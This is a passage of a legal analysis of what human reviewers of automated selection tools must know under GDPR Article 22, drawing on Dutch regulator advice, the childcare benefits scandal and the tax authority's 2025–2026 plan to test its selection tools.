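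In paragraph 194 the court ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own assessment criteria, or the weight of those criteria, without human intervention or review. It added in paragraph 195 that such systems could make the individual review pointless, because it may be impossible to understand why an opaque program produced a match. It also feared that passengers would lose an effective remedy in court, particularly if they wanted to challenge the result as discriminatory.

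Supporters of the system reading can rely on paragraph 195, but only by analogy. The PNR Directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, and the ban on self-learning systems follows from that word, which does not appear in Article 22. The Directive also expressly requires human review of every match, whereas the GDPR permits some decisions without prior review. Finally, the court was judging the screening of all passengers on a flight when none of them was suspected of anything, a very serious interference with privacy that called for strict safeguards.

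A PNR reviewer usually cannot write to the passenger and ask for documents. If the program gives no reason for the match, the reviewer may have nothing to examine, which is why opacity defeats the review. A tax official who cannot see the reason for a flag still has the return and the bank's figures, and can write to the taxpayer. The argument in paragraph 195 is therefore strongest for predictions that no document could confirm or refute, and weakest for questions like whether a receipt exists.

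The AP nevertheless applied the reasoning to tax and benefits in 2024. It wrote that a public body cannot use a selection rule if nobody can properly test its criteria, as with the weights in a neural network, because doing so could deprive people of an effective remedy. This is broader than paragraph 194, where the court excluded systems that change themselves. A neural network whose weights stay fixed after training does not change itself, although it may be just as opaque. By March 2025 the AP was a little more open to such models, and noted that techniques under development might give enough insight into them for meaningful intervention.

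### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority had already run the kind of review that the AP's 2024 standard would exclude. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being incorrect or fraudulent. Officials manually checked the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The AP fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory processing that included this use of nationality.

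The officials could check facts in the file, such as childcare contracts and payments, but they could not see that nationality had helped to select it for review. An official who examined each application scrupulously, and found a real mistake in many of them, would have made defensible corrections while foreign parents were checked far more often than Dutch parents with equally careless paperwork. Knowing the facts of a case does not expose that kind of error, because each correction is defensible when the file is viewed alone. This seems to me a better argument for requiring reviewers to understand the system than the AP's own, since it does not depend on doubting what the official found.

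Knowing the model's factors has limits, however. The model was only one cause of the scandal. The authorities also pursued parents through separate fraud investigations and reclaimed a whole year's benefit over minor mistakes, and an official who knew every factor in the model would still have had to apply those rules. An individual official also sees only a small and unrepresentative part of the output. Someone who knows that nationality is a factor can object to it at once, but another factor's correlation with nationality shows up only in statistics across thousands of files. The controller has to look for such correlations in those statistics, as the AP's separate conditions on discrimination require.

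### Can reviewers learn this much?

Apart from the Spanish authority and, in its strictest phrase, the AP, the regulators do not require a reviewer to know a system's internal workings. The usual objection to the system reading, that hardly any reviewer can master a machine-learning model, is decisive against such a requirement. But the ICO's three abilities involve the kind of knowledge a doctor needs to use a blood test well: what the test measures, how often it is wrong and which medicines distort it. The doctor does not need to know the chemistry.

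Training cannot teach reviewers why a rule exists if the organisation itself no longer knows. The tax authority's answers to the AP showed that for almost 15% of its selection tools, nobody had recorded how the selection criteria came about. For older tools, the controller may have to reconstruct the reasons before it can give reviewers even a broad outline.

A harder version of the objection is that experts in tax, medicine or social work are not statisticians, and a little knowledge can mislead them. Suppose that 5,000 out of 100,000 tax returns contain a serious error, and a tool catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It flags 4,000 returns with an error and 9,500 without one, so only about 30% of the flags are right. An official who has learned in training that the tool "finds 80% of errors" may well believe that a flagged return has an 80% chance of being wrong, and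 would then understand the system worse than a colleague who was told nothing.

The AP's remedy is for reviewers to have a basic knowledge of statistics. It may be more reliable for the controller to calculate the figure and tell officials that, for this type of flag, about seven in ten returns turn out to be fine. The figure has to come from checks that were themselves sound, or it will only reflect earlier officials' deference to the tool. But officials can use it without training in probability, and they can learn more from it about the known errors than from a description of the algorithm.

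Where the subject and the technology are both difficult, the AP proposes a "team-in-the-loop", in which the people who decide about the data subject work with colleagues who know how to evaluate the algorithm. It acknowledges that evaluating an algorithm can be more complex than making the decision, and that in medicine, for instance, one person may be unable to specialise in both. The AP also uses the term for a process in which different people check the input, assess partial results and review the final output, and for sharing responsibility so that no single reviewer carries the whole mental load.

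A team can supply knowledge that no member has alone, but the 2018 guidelines on Article 22 say that oversight should be carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. If a doctor does not understand the model and a data scientist does not know the patient, each may assume that the other has dealt with a doubtful point. A team probably satisfies the guidelines if the person who decides can ask the technical colleague about the particular output and get an answer before the decision takes effect. A manual that the data scientists wrote two years ago is useful training material, but it does not make them part of the review.

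Involving a data scientist is also expensive, and no tax authority will do it for each of 13,500 flags. An authority could reserve joint review for outputs with low confidence scores, unusual cases, and cases where the official disagrees with the tool's output but cannot say why. Officials would still review most flags alone, so they need to understand the system well enough to recognise when to ask for help.

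A team with mixed expertise may test a system without reviewing individual decisions. In February 2026 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) assessed the tax authority's plan to have multidisciplinary teams with legal, technical and ethical knowledge test its selection tools. The teams are to start with the tools that could do most harm and finish testing those by the end of 2026. They examine tools and processes and do not decide anyone's tax, but their findings could give officials the list of known errors they need. The AP's *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) reports that respondents to its consultation also valued a diverse team, but as a contribution to fair decision-making. A diverse group of tax officials may still contain no one who understands the model.

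Teams and training do not answer the objection that a system can follow a good rule and still go wrong because of the data. In one of the AP's examples, an algorithm may draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person has a protected address. In another, software reports an employee for poor performance, and the manager sees immediately that the alert concerns the wrong person but has never learned how to change it in the system. The manager could see the mistake without understanding how the software measures performance. A specialist who knew the scoring formula but had never met the employees would have missed it.

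Understanding the system helps a reviewer look in the right place. An official who knows that the address field is decisive, and that protected addresses appear as blanks, will question whether a blank is a real irregularity, while one who knows only that the tool "detects irregularities" may assume it is. Some respondents to the AP's consultation wanted the interface to let reviewers correct or delete data, which would let them act on what they find. But the official must still find out whether this person has a protected address, and the tool cannot supply that fact, because its absence from the data caused the error.

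## What the reviewer must establish about the case independently

An official who telephones the taxpayer and learns that the address is protected has dealt with the blank field without knowing anything about the tool. Supporters of the case reading would extend this to the whole decision, arguing that if reviewers decide a case from facts they have gathered themselves, what they know about the software should make no difference.

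### The argument from full reassessment

The argument is strongest when the reviewer redoes the entire job. The official asks for the receipts and applies the tax rule on medical costs to work out an amount. Every reason the official could give for that amount concerns the receipts or the rule, and deleting the flag would change none of them. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and this decision does not seem to rest on it even partly, so the official should not need to know why the software flagged the file.

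The reviewer must actually gather the facts and apply the rule, even if the result would have been the same. A bank employee who follows every score has relied on the score, even where studying the applicant's income would have led to the same refusal.

Suppose a tool flags a tax return and an official then disallows a deduction. To judge whether the decision was based on the flag, it is fairer to compare it with what the same official would have done if the return had come up in a random sample than with what would have happened if nobody had opened the file. If the official would have asked for the same receipts and drawn the same conclusion, the flag was the reason for the check but not for its result. Without any check, the deduction would have stood, so under that comparison every correction after a flag would count as based on the flag, however the official reviewed the file.

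Çapkurt's reading of the SCHUFA judgment in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG, het EVRM en het Handvest* (2025) fits this test. She concludes that whether a decision is based solely on profiling depends on how the profile affects what its recipient does or fails to do. Her formula does not include what the recipient knows about the profile. She adds that nobody can judge the effect unless the controller discloses how it reached the decision. In her account, the court could judge it in SCHUFA only because the bank was open about refusing almost everyone with an insufficient score.

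### The government's letter of December 2024

The Dutch government adopted a similar argument. On 3 December 2024, three state secretaries responded to the AP's advice on selection tools in a letter to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2024). They reasoned that selecting a file on the basis of a profile does not make the final decision one based on a profile. If profiling does not influence the decision, they argued, the legal effect is entirely separate from the profiling. They considered this condition met when an official handles the file manually and at least checks whether the assumption behind the selection holds in that case.

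The AP's advice contains nearly the same sentence, followed by the exception for officials who do not know exactly how the selection rule works. The state secretaries left that exception out, and their letter does not mention what the official must know about the tool. It is hard to tell whether they meant anything by this. They were explaining why the tools needed no new legislation, and a condition about officials' knowledge would have complicated the message.

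The government's wording then changed. In the March 2025 reply to Ergin about SCHUFA, Struycken, one of the three, wrote that an official must know how the automated process works to judge whether a selection was right (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens*, 2025). By July, Van Marum and Struycken listed both requirements: the official must know how the process works and shape the decision, and must in any case check the assumption (*Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP) aan de Minister en Staatssecretaris*, 2025). They added that there was no definitive answer yet to what makes human intervention meaningful. The December letter is therefore the best official text for the reading that a reviewer must know the facts of the case, but the government no longer relies on it alone.

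The advice of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) is less consistent than its exception suggests. In its general discussion of risk selection, the AP wrote that a decision is still fully automated if in fact only the computer decides, for instance about a home visit, and the official also does not know precisely how the rule works. Read literally, this means the official's ignorance of the rule matters only when the official is not really deciding anything. The AP also wrote that a profiling rule creates a risk that something generally true of a group is false of a particular person, and that checking the assumption removes this risk. Both passages lend some support to the view that a reviewer must know the facts of the case. The summary at the front of the advice supports it less, because there the AP simply requires knowledge of the process.

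### The duty to gather the facts

Dutch public bodies also have a duty under the General Administrative Law Act (*Algemene wet bestuursrecht*) to gather the necessary knowledge of the relevant facts and of the interests they have to weigh when preparing a decision, whether or not they use an algorithm. The state secretaries and the AP both refer to this duty as one of the safeguards for automated decisions.

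The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) concluded from the Act that a body must take account of relevant information it already holds, including information that helps the citizen. The AP also expects the body to send the file to a human if it may contain relevant information that the system cannot process. An example would be an old letter in which the taxpayer explains a chronic illness, since a selection rule that compares amounts cannot process the letter.

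For many unfavourable decisions, the Act also requires the body to let the person respond first. The AP infers that a computer cannot make such decisions alone, because the system cannot predict whether or how the person will respond. The Act exempts most decisions about money, including tax assessments, from the requirement to hear the person first, as long as a later objection can completely undo the harm. Even then, the AP wants a human to handle surprising or relatively large amounts that someone must pay quickly and that might force them into irreversible steps, such as selling a house.

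This gives the case reading only limited support. The duty to gather facts falls on the organisation, which can sometimes fulfil it by computer, as when it automatically assesses returns that the tool did not select. The duty therefore determines what a public body's decision requires, but not how much of that a human must contribute. It also does not bind private lenders, whose duties to investigate come from other laws.

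Whether selecting a file affects the decision is a question of fact, and the December letter assumes that it does not. The state secretaries promised to look at some tools in practice, and Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) carried out the resulting study, *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*. They held group interviews with eleven public service bodies. A substantial share saw no connection between a file's selection and its assessment, because they believed officials treat the contents of a selected file no differently.

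But the researchers did not examine how anyone used the tools, so this is only what the organisations believe, and it is not obvious how they would know. An official may sincerely report treating flagged files like any others and still check them more closely. Some of the organisations were also still working out which selection tools they had.

### What makes a finding independent

A review's independence depends on where the reviewer gets the facts, when they see the system's output, and what they are free to weigh. A review can be independent in one of these respects but not in the others.

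Only the taxpayer or another register can explain why a protected address appears as a blank. The AP therefore wants reviewers to be able to contact the person about an unusual or missing value. Levitina, in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, reads the 2018 guidelines as telling reviewers to consider multiple sources of information so that they do not rely too heavily on the automated result. This is a little stronger than the guidelines' own phrase, "all the relevant data", which does not specify a number of sources. Counting sources can also mislead, because an official who confirms a salary in the same employer's data that the tool used has not checked it.

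Sometimes a reviewer can spot an error without any new data, as in the AP's example of the misplaced comma. An official who sees €4,850 for one session of physiotherapy will suspect that the taxpayer meant €485 or less. The figure is in the system, but the official recognises the likely error from general knowledge of roughly what physiotherapy costs. Someone still has to check the invoice to confirm it.

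The order of events matters because people tend to hold on to the first figure or label they see, which psychologists call anchoring. In another of the AP's examples, a delivery company receives a customer's complaint about a courier. An algorithm uses the customer's rating to select complaints for investigation. A human assessor reads the same complaint and considers whether it is specific and serious, since a vague one may be an attempt to harass the courier. Only then does the company decide. An assessor who reads the complaint before learning what the algorithm selected can form an independent opinion. A tax official can't be quite as independent, because the official knows that the selection tool chose the file and that something may be wrong with it. But the official can go through the return before finding out which item caused the flag.

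The AP's third example shows why reviewers also need freedom to weigh new factors. An algorithm marks a warehouse worker as underperforming because the worker clocked in later than colleagues, but the assessor sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. The clock-in time is correct, but the conclusion is wrong, and the assessor can change it only if the employer allows a good reason for lateness to count. The AP therefore advises controllers not to treat their list of relevant factors as complete, though it accepts that controllers may limit what reviewers add.

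An organisation can take away a reviewer's freedom to decide without changing the software. The AP gives the example of an insurance claims intermediary that instructs both the algorithm's designers and the human assessors not to decide in policyholders' favour too often. An assessor could personally investigate a claim before seeing any output and still not be free to pay it.

### Binns on individual justice

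The AP bases its view of the human role partly on the work of Reuben Binns, whom it cites for the idea that Article 22 implies a kind of cooperation, in which algorithms reflect general patterns and humans attend to each person's circumstances. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022; first published online in 2020) starts from the notion that each case deserves to be assessed on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. Binns calls this individual justice and argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it.

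Binns's earlier paper, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), traces the idea to Aristotle and to the German legal concept of *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case. A human in the loop may serve it by examining information the algorithm does not consider and reasoning about mitigating circumstances in ways an algorithm could not. This is difficult to automate. The warehouse employer could add a field for dentist's appointments, but it would then need others for funerals, broken-down trains and sick children, whereas a person can recognise a good reason that nobody thought of in advance.

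This argument is harder to make than it was in 2019. A language model can now read a worker's email about the dentist and treat the appointment as an excuse, so software does not always need a field for every reason. People also generalise. The official suspects a misplaced comma because they have seen many invoices. A moral argument that the 2019 paper also reports may hold up better. It holds that judging someone by a generalisation about similar people is inconsistent with "respect based on the unique personality each of us possesses". This does not depend on what software can notice, but it concerns how people are treated, and a hurried official who spends two minutes on the file shows little respect for anyone's personality either.

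Individual justice can also conflict with treating like cases alike, as when one manager excuses the dentist's appointment and another does not. Respondents quoted in *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), raised a worse possibility. A reviewer might follow the algorithm for one group of people and use human insight for another, which they called selective automation bias. If the second group gets most of the exceptions, human judgment has made the process less fair. The AP itself warns that considering more variables is not always better, because reviewers have biases too.

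How much freedom a reviewer needs to weigh the facts depends on the rule. The Dutch legislature let public bodies automate decisions that don't involve profiling, partly because human intervention adds nothing where the law leaves little to judge, as when a body awards child benefit or adjusts a student grant to a parent's income. A deduction for medical costs is closer to those cases than to the warehouse case. If the taxpayer never paid the bill, no mitigating circumstance entitles them to the deduction. The official needs independent facts but not much freedom to weigh them. Binns's argument has more force where the rule requires a judgment about a person, such as whether someone is a poor employee.

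Knowledge of the system still matters if Binns's argument is right, because a reviewer looking for information that the algorithm did not use needs at least a rough idea of what it did use.

### Can a full reassessment replace knowledge of the system?

The AP warned that a reviewer without insight into the algorithm would in effect have to redo the whole assessment. Those who think the reviewer must know the facts of the case, rather than how the system works, can reply that the reviewer should do exactly that.

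The AP's remark is ambiguous, and the AP did not mean it as a concession. The "entire process" that the uninformed reviewer must re-evaluate could be the decision about the person, which a competent official can make afresh, or the steps the algorithm took from data to output, which an uninformed official cannot retrace.

If the AP meant the decision about the person, though, redoing that decision seems to be enough. Once the official has established the facts and applied the rule, the decision no longer relies on the system's output. The flag may still have made the official read the receipts more suspiciously, but a controller might deal with that better by changing what the official sees first than by explaining the selection rule. Under Article 22, an official who genuinely and completely reassesses the case should therefore not need to understand the system. If so, some respondents to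 the AP's consultation went too far in saying that meaningful intervention is impossible wherever people cannot understand the algorithm.

Whether anyone will do a complete reassessment depends on what the software is for. In the earlier example, a tool flagged 13,500 of 100,000 tax returns. If officials reassess all the flagged returns from scratch, the tool still saves them from checking the other 86,500. But if a bank uses a score to decide on loans and its employees assess every applicant from scratch, the score saves almost no work, and the bank will soon want them to look at less. Reviewers can therefore realistically reassess cases in full instead of understanding the system when the tool only selects cases for review, and perhaps when decisions are rare and serious, such as dismissals, but not in most mass scoring.

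Small public bodies may have the greatest need to rely on thorough case review in place of knowledge about the tool. Drouen and colleagues found that knowledge about selection tools appeared insufficient across the bodies they surveyed, although the large ones seemed to have enough. Only 42% of the 86 bodies completed the questionnaire, so the finding is tentative. A body that cannot yet explain its tool to its officials may still be able to have them decide the selected cases thoroughly.

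However, as in the childcare benefits scandal, reassessing each case cannot show whether the right people were selected for review. Çapkurt mentions that DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used risk profiling to choose which students to investigate, which led to indirect discrimination. This limit does not refute the argument about Article 22, which concerns the basis of each individual decision. But a controller whose reviewers examine cases thoroughly instead of learning how the system works needs someone else to check for discrimination.

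### Knowing what to look for

The December letter suggests that a reviewer needs some knowledge of the system, because an official cannot check the assumption behind a selection without knowing what that assumption is.

An official who checks the entire return can avoid this problem. A full check covers the first-time buyer's mortgage interest, for example, whether or not the official knows that it caused the flag. Once the official has established that this year's return is right, even an assumption that no document could confirm no longer matters, such as that people the authority has corrected before will err again. But an official who checks only part of a return does need to know why it was flagged. This is knowledge about the system, but one line in the file would be enough, and the official could read it after a first look at the return.

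Reviewers who see only what the system processed are in a weaker position. However conscientious they are, they can correct a misreading of the data but will repeat any mistake in it. This is an objection to badly arranged reviews, not to the case reading, under which such reviews are also inadequate. The AP asks controllers whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm and, if not, whether they can get it.

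But access alone may not help. Respondents to the consultation pointed out that people concentrate on the information in front of them and overlook what is missing, a tendency known as "what you see is all there is". An official with full access to the archive will not search it for the taxpayer's letter about a chronic illness without some reason to think that such a letter might exist. The controller can supply a reason by telling officials which sources the tool leaves out, which is again a small piece of knowledge about the system. Or it can have officials ask every selected taxpayer whether there is anything the officials should know. Asking works even if nobody understands the tool, but it puts more of the work on the taxpayer.

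### The burden on the person

Independent fact-finding burdens the people being checked, which supporters of the case reading tend to overlook. If officials asked all 13,500 flagged taxpayers in the example for receipts, about seven in ten letters would go to people whose returns were fine. The AP warns that people may experience a request for more information as negative and that further investigation can affect them significantly. Its 2024 advice treated ordinary questions as a minor burden, but a thorough reviewer may go beyond them.

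Data protection law also limits what the reviewer may collect. Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, controllers may process only the personal data they need for their purpose. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health information, including a diagnosis revealed by a medical receipt. The GDPR requires the reviewer to be independent of the tool, but a reviewer who asks for complete medical records for that purpose may still breach it.

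Data minimisation allows the official to collect the facts needed to decide correctly, but not the extra facts that a cautious or curious reviewer might want. To allow a deduction, the official has to know what the taxpayer paid and for what kind of care, but probably doesn't need the doctor's notes. The official can first check what the authority already holds. The AP suggests that training should cover how requests affect people, what alternatives there are to contacting them, and when further investigation is useful.

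Knowing how the system works can reduce this burden. An official who knows that a certain rule mostly catches typing errors will look for one before writing to anyone. Without that knowledge, the official has to investigate more widely to be equally sure, and the taxpayer has to answer more questions.

### Predictions

Some outputs concern facts that already exist, even when the system expresses them as probabilities. Rotterdam used an algorithm to calculate how likely welfare recipients were to commit fraud, and according to Çapkurt, it marked young mothers and people with limited Dutch in particular as risks. An official can still investigate whether a particular recipient concealed income, and the answer does not depend on the score, though it may be hard to find.

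A reviewer cannot verify a prediction about the future in the same way, because no document shows whether an applicant will repay a loan over the next five years. Supporters of the case reading can answer that the employee does not have to verify the prediction, and can instead apply the bank's lending rules to the applicant's current income, rent and debts. This works if the rules depend only on present facts. If the employee has to judge whether the applicant will repay, that judgment is independent of the system, but it is another prediction and may be worse than the score, so the applicant may be no better off. Where all the evidence for the prediction is inside the system, as it can be in air passenger screening, the reviewer may have nothing else to examine.

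The AP describes algorithms, still in development, that infer a job applicant's leadership qualities from writing style. In its example, an assessor interviews an applicant and concludes from experience that the person would not lead well, but the algorithm has given the cover letter a 9. The assessor has an independent source in the interview and may be entirely free to reject the applicant, but may still start to doubt this judgment because an impression from an interview is harder to explain than a number.

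More facts about the applicant may not settle the matter, because no document records leadership. Writing down the reasons for the impression before seeing the score would help the assessor resist the score's influence, but would not show whether the impression or the score deserves more trust. Some knowledge of the system might show that. An assessor who knows that the 9 reflects only the style of a cover letter, which the applicant may not have written, has a good reason to rely on the interview.

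## Matching the knowledge to the case: the Dutch tax authority's selection tools

The knowledge a reviewer needs to notice a wrong output depends on the tool and the kind of mistake. The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, has more than 100 selection tools, and since 2025 the AP has pressed it to examine them one by one. Their correspondence is the most detailed account so far of what a regulator expects officials to know, and it also shows how little the tax authority knew about some of its own tools.

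### The AP's findings of August 2025

In March 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) asked the tax authority for details of every selection tool in use. The AP's *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), the explanation attached to its letter of 8 August, reports the results. Almost three quarters of the tools belong to the departments for individuals and for small and medium-sized businesses. The oldest dates from the mid-1990s. For more than 15% of the tools, the tax authority could not say when it had started using them.

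The tax authority reported that humans are involved after selection for more than three quarters of the tools. Almost 15% have no human involvement, and the authority did not know about a small remainder. These figures are not enough to determine whether Article 22 applies, so the AP told the authority to investigate whether the human involvement is meaningful and whether the tools without it have serious effects.

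The authority had assessed few of its tools for risk or bias, which also limited what anyone could have taught the officials. The GDPR usually requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people, for this kind of profiling. The authority had carried one out for fewer than 10% of the tools. It had tested very few for bias, although more than 20% use protected characteristics such as age, marital status, sex or nationality. Some of these characteristics matter for tax law itself, for instance where a rule has an age limit.

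The selection criteria came from general experience for 40% of the tools and from statistical analysis for fewer than 10%. The AP does not accept experience as an objective justification. An experienced official may well be right that first-time buyers often make mistakes, and can easily explain this to a colleague, but neither can learn from experience alone how often the rule selects a correct return or whose returns it selects. For most of these tools, training could therefore probably have covered the reasons for the rules but not their error rates.

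### Three demands and a disputed word

The AP set three requirements for the officials who handle selected files. First, they must have all the data relevant to the decision, including anything the taxpayer can add, and be able to take individual circumstances into account. Second, they must be competent to take the decision, which requires information and training, and they must understand at least in outline how the tool selects a file and how their own assessment affects the result. Third, they must be able and willing to go against the algorithm, and must not be too quick to accept its reasons for selecting a file. If time pressure or a confusing system hinders them, the decision may still count as solely automated.

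The AP therefore expects the same official to know the facts of the case and something about the tool. The demand about going against the algorithm is separate, because an official could have both kinds of knowledge and still be too rushed to use either.

The tax authority prefers to speak of a meaningful human "contribution" to a decision rather than human intervention. The AP does not report why, but the preference fits Dutch administrative law, where the decision is normally the tax assessment. On that reading, an official who handles a flagged return is contributing to a decision that has not yet been made. The AP answered that "decision" has a broader meaning in Article 22. It also warned that profiling does not become lawful just because a human intervenes after the decision. It presumably meant a decision that already affects the taxpayer, since in its own analysis the official always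 acts after the selection.

"Contribution" could suggest a lower standard than the AP's test, because an official who adds a note to the file has contributed something. The AP's test is whether a human assessment, rather than the computer, determines the consequences. But the AP also wrote in the same passage that the intervention must "contribute" meaningfully to decision-making, so the two sides may be closer than the difference in wording suggests.

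### The plan of December 2025

State secretary Heijnen told parliament on 10 September 2025 that the tax authority would write the plan the AP had asked for. The authority delivered it on 1 December. The plan, *PID Selectie-instrumenten* (2025), covers 102 tools and ranks them by the number of returns they affect and by several risk factors: whether they use sensitive data or protected characteristics, whether they predate the GDPR, and whether a human is involved. Four tools received very high priority and nine high priority. The authority could not yet rank 23, because nobody had stated how many returns they affect.

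Judging by their names, three of the four top-priority tools select people for purposes other than finding errors. One selects people to invite to file a return, another selects people who can use a shortened return, and the third selects people who should get a letter about a possible refund. If the refund tool wrongly leaves someone out, no official sees that person's file, so an official's knowledge cannot help.

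For each tool, a team first tests the individual selection rules, then the tool as a whole, and then the process around it, including human involvement. It also examines whether the tool selects a particular group too often. To judge this, the authority needs to know how often checks of selected returns lead to corrections, and what officials find when they handle returns picked at random. The plan estimates 264 working days per tool in the first phase, more than a year's work for one person. It excludes repairing past decisions that officials made with tools that fail the test.

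The plan also includes working out what knowledge each group of employees needs, so in December 2025 the authority had not yet settled what an official must know. But its glossary defined meaningful human intervention, using the AP's wording from October 2024. Under that definition, the official must be able to judge whether the selection was right, and must therefore know how the process works. The requirement to consider all relevant data appears only in the entry on automated decision-making, which the authority took from the state advocate.

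### The AP's assessment of February 2026

In its letter of 23 February 2026, *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak*, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) called the tax authority's plan a solid basis for improvement but said that its success depended on how the tax authority carried it out. Delays, including in changing the tools, could lead to heavier enforcement.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) also objected to the definition. In the annex to its letter, *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*, it wrote that the definition seemed to depend heavily on whether the official can judge the selection. It then repeated its August demands that the official understand the tool in outline, have all the data relevant to the decision, and be able to consider individual circumstances and change the automated decision.

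So the AP found that its own 2024 wording was not a complete definition. An official who understood the tool perfectly could meet that definition without access to the taxpayer's receipts. This exchange is the clearest evidence that the AP now requires both kinds of knowledge. It also makes the stricter reading of the 2024 advice, under which officials must know the "precise working" of a selection rule, harder to defend, because the AP could have insisted on precision but again asked for an outline. A court could still take a different view, and the AP said it would return to the definition in its progress meetings with the authority.

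### The government letter and the agencies' response

Two documents that parliament received in June 2026 are possible sources of official support for the case reading. Both respond to the study by Drouen and colleagues of how public bodies use selection tools. The Ministerie van BZK's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026) is a letter of 12 June from the Dutch interior ministry. The NPD, the network of public service agencies that commissioned the study, wrote its *Bestuurlijke reactie op Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (2026) in February.

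The ministry wrote that after a selection, an employee always deals with the substance of the file before taking any decision with legal effects, and that this means there is always meaningful human intervention in between. Neither the letter nor the NPD sets any requirement for what this employee must know about the tool. The NPD only repeats the view of many agencies that selection does not change how an employee handles a file.

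Neither document contrasts knowledge of the facts with understanding of the tool. At most, the ministry's wording implies that an official who handles the substance of a file would qualify, even without knowing anything about the tool. But the ministry was summarising what agencies had told the researchers, and it expects the AP's supervision of the tax authority to clarify the rules further. The AP's February annex addresses the point directly and deserves more weight.

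The word "always" also overstates the evidence. The ministry acknowledges that the study's findings do not generalise to all public bodies. The NPD more cautiously reports no sign of fully automated decisions based on profiling and adds that the study was not representative. In the Ministerie van BZK's *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, the ministry agrees that researchers still need to find out how selection affects the way employees handle files and reach decisions, so nobody can yet be sure that the intervention is always meaningful.

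The NPD wants to keep to the existing rules for now because additional ones could make the tools harder or impossible to use. According to Drouen and colleagues, employees train through e-learning courses, though some bodies are starting to tailor the training. Even the large bodies lagged behind in specialist knowledge of discrimination.

### Progress towards the deadline

The tax authority aims to finish testing the tools with high and very high priority by 31 December 2026. On 1 September the finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) sent parliament a progress report, *Stand-van-zakenbrief Bijlage 1* (2026), with its letter *Stand-van-zakenbrief Belastingdienst* (2026). According to the report, the authority adopted a common set of tests early in the year and sent the first completed tests to the AP in July. The schedule was under pressure and the authority was adding staff, but it still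 intended to test 40 tools in 2026, including all the riskiest, and the rest by the end of 2027.

None of the completed tests had led the authority to change a tool, which may be a good sign. However, the report does not state how many tests the authority had completed, and the AP intends to recheck every test finished in 2026. A tool can also pass even if the officials who use it lack the knowledge the AP requires, unless the test of the surrounding process covers that knowledge.

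### An invented example

Suppose a tool flags 1,000 tax returns, of which 300 contain an error. One official confirms 90% of the flags, whether or not the return contains an error. This official corrects 270 of the returns with errors and 630 of the 700 without. Only 30% of the corrections are right, the same share as among the flags, so the review has added no information.

A second official asks for documents, which reveal 90% of the errors and confirm 95% of the correct returns. This official finds the same 270 errors but wrongly corrects only 35 people. The other 595 avoid a wrong correction only because of the documents, and the official doesn't need to know anything about the tool.

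Knowing about the tool without seeing the documents would help less. Suppose 400 of the flags come from a rule that is right 60% of the time, and 600 from a rule that is right 10% of the time. A third official, who knows these rates but sees no documents, corrects every return the better rule flagged and clears the rest. The official catches 240 errors but wrongly corrects 160 returns. This is much better than confirming nearly everything, but much worse than checking receipts.

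The rates are more useful when time is short. If an official can check documents in only 400 files and must accept the rest unchecked, choosing the files at random will uncover about 108 errors, while choosing the 400 that the better rule flagged will uncover 216.

| What the official does | Errors corrected | Correct returns wrongly corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms 90% of flags regardless of the truth | 270 | 630 |
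| Knows how reliable each rule is, sees no documents | 240 | 160 |
| Checks documents in all 1,000 files | 270 | 35 |
| Checks documents in 400 random files | 108 | 14 |
| Checks documents in the 400 files from the better rule | 216 | 8 |

The example favours the case reading as long as documents are available and officials have time to read them. Its figures depend on the assumption that documents clear 95% of correct returns, which is plausible for pharmacy bills but perhaps not for a cash business with poor records.

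Suppose that 60% of the 700 wrong flags fall on a group that makes up 20% of the people who file returns. The group then gets 420 wrong flags and everyone else gets 280, so someone in the group is six times as likely to get one. If the official who checks all the documents is equally accurate for everyone, about 21 people in the group still get a wrong correction. The other 399 find their receipts, send them in and hear that everything is fine, and each of their files looks like a successful review.

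An official cannot see the pattern in a single file, or in any number of files if they do not record who belongs to the group. If that is recorded, an official with 50 typical files would see about 21 wrongly flagged people from the group and 14 from outside it. That might raise a suspicion, but the official would also need to know that the group is only a fifth of all filers, and whether its members make mistakes more often. To find the cause, the official would need to know the selection criteria as well.

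The AP recommends comparing the tool's selections with a random sample, which would reveal part of the problem. A group's large share of the flags does not prove discrimination, because the authority may be able to justify the difference. But the difference would be hard to justify if the group's returns in the random sample contained errors no more often than anyone else's.

The authority cannot make this comparison without knowing who belongs to the group, which often means using sensitive data. In August 2026 the AP advised that the tax authority may use such data to test for bias in exceptional cases, if it is strictly necessary and the safeguards are adequate. An agency can also test a tool without seeing the data, using a method that the CPB, the Dutch government's economic research institute, developed with the national statistics office and the employee insurance agency UWV. The method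 links the agency's selections to the statistics office's records on characteristics such as sex and migration background. It can also show unequal treatment when people rather than software make the selection.

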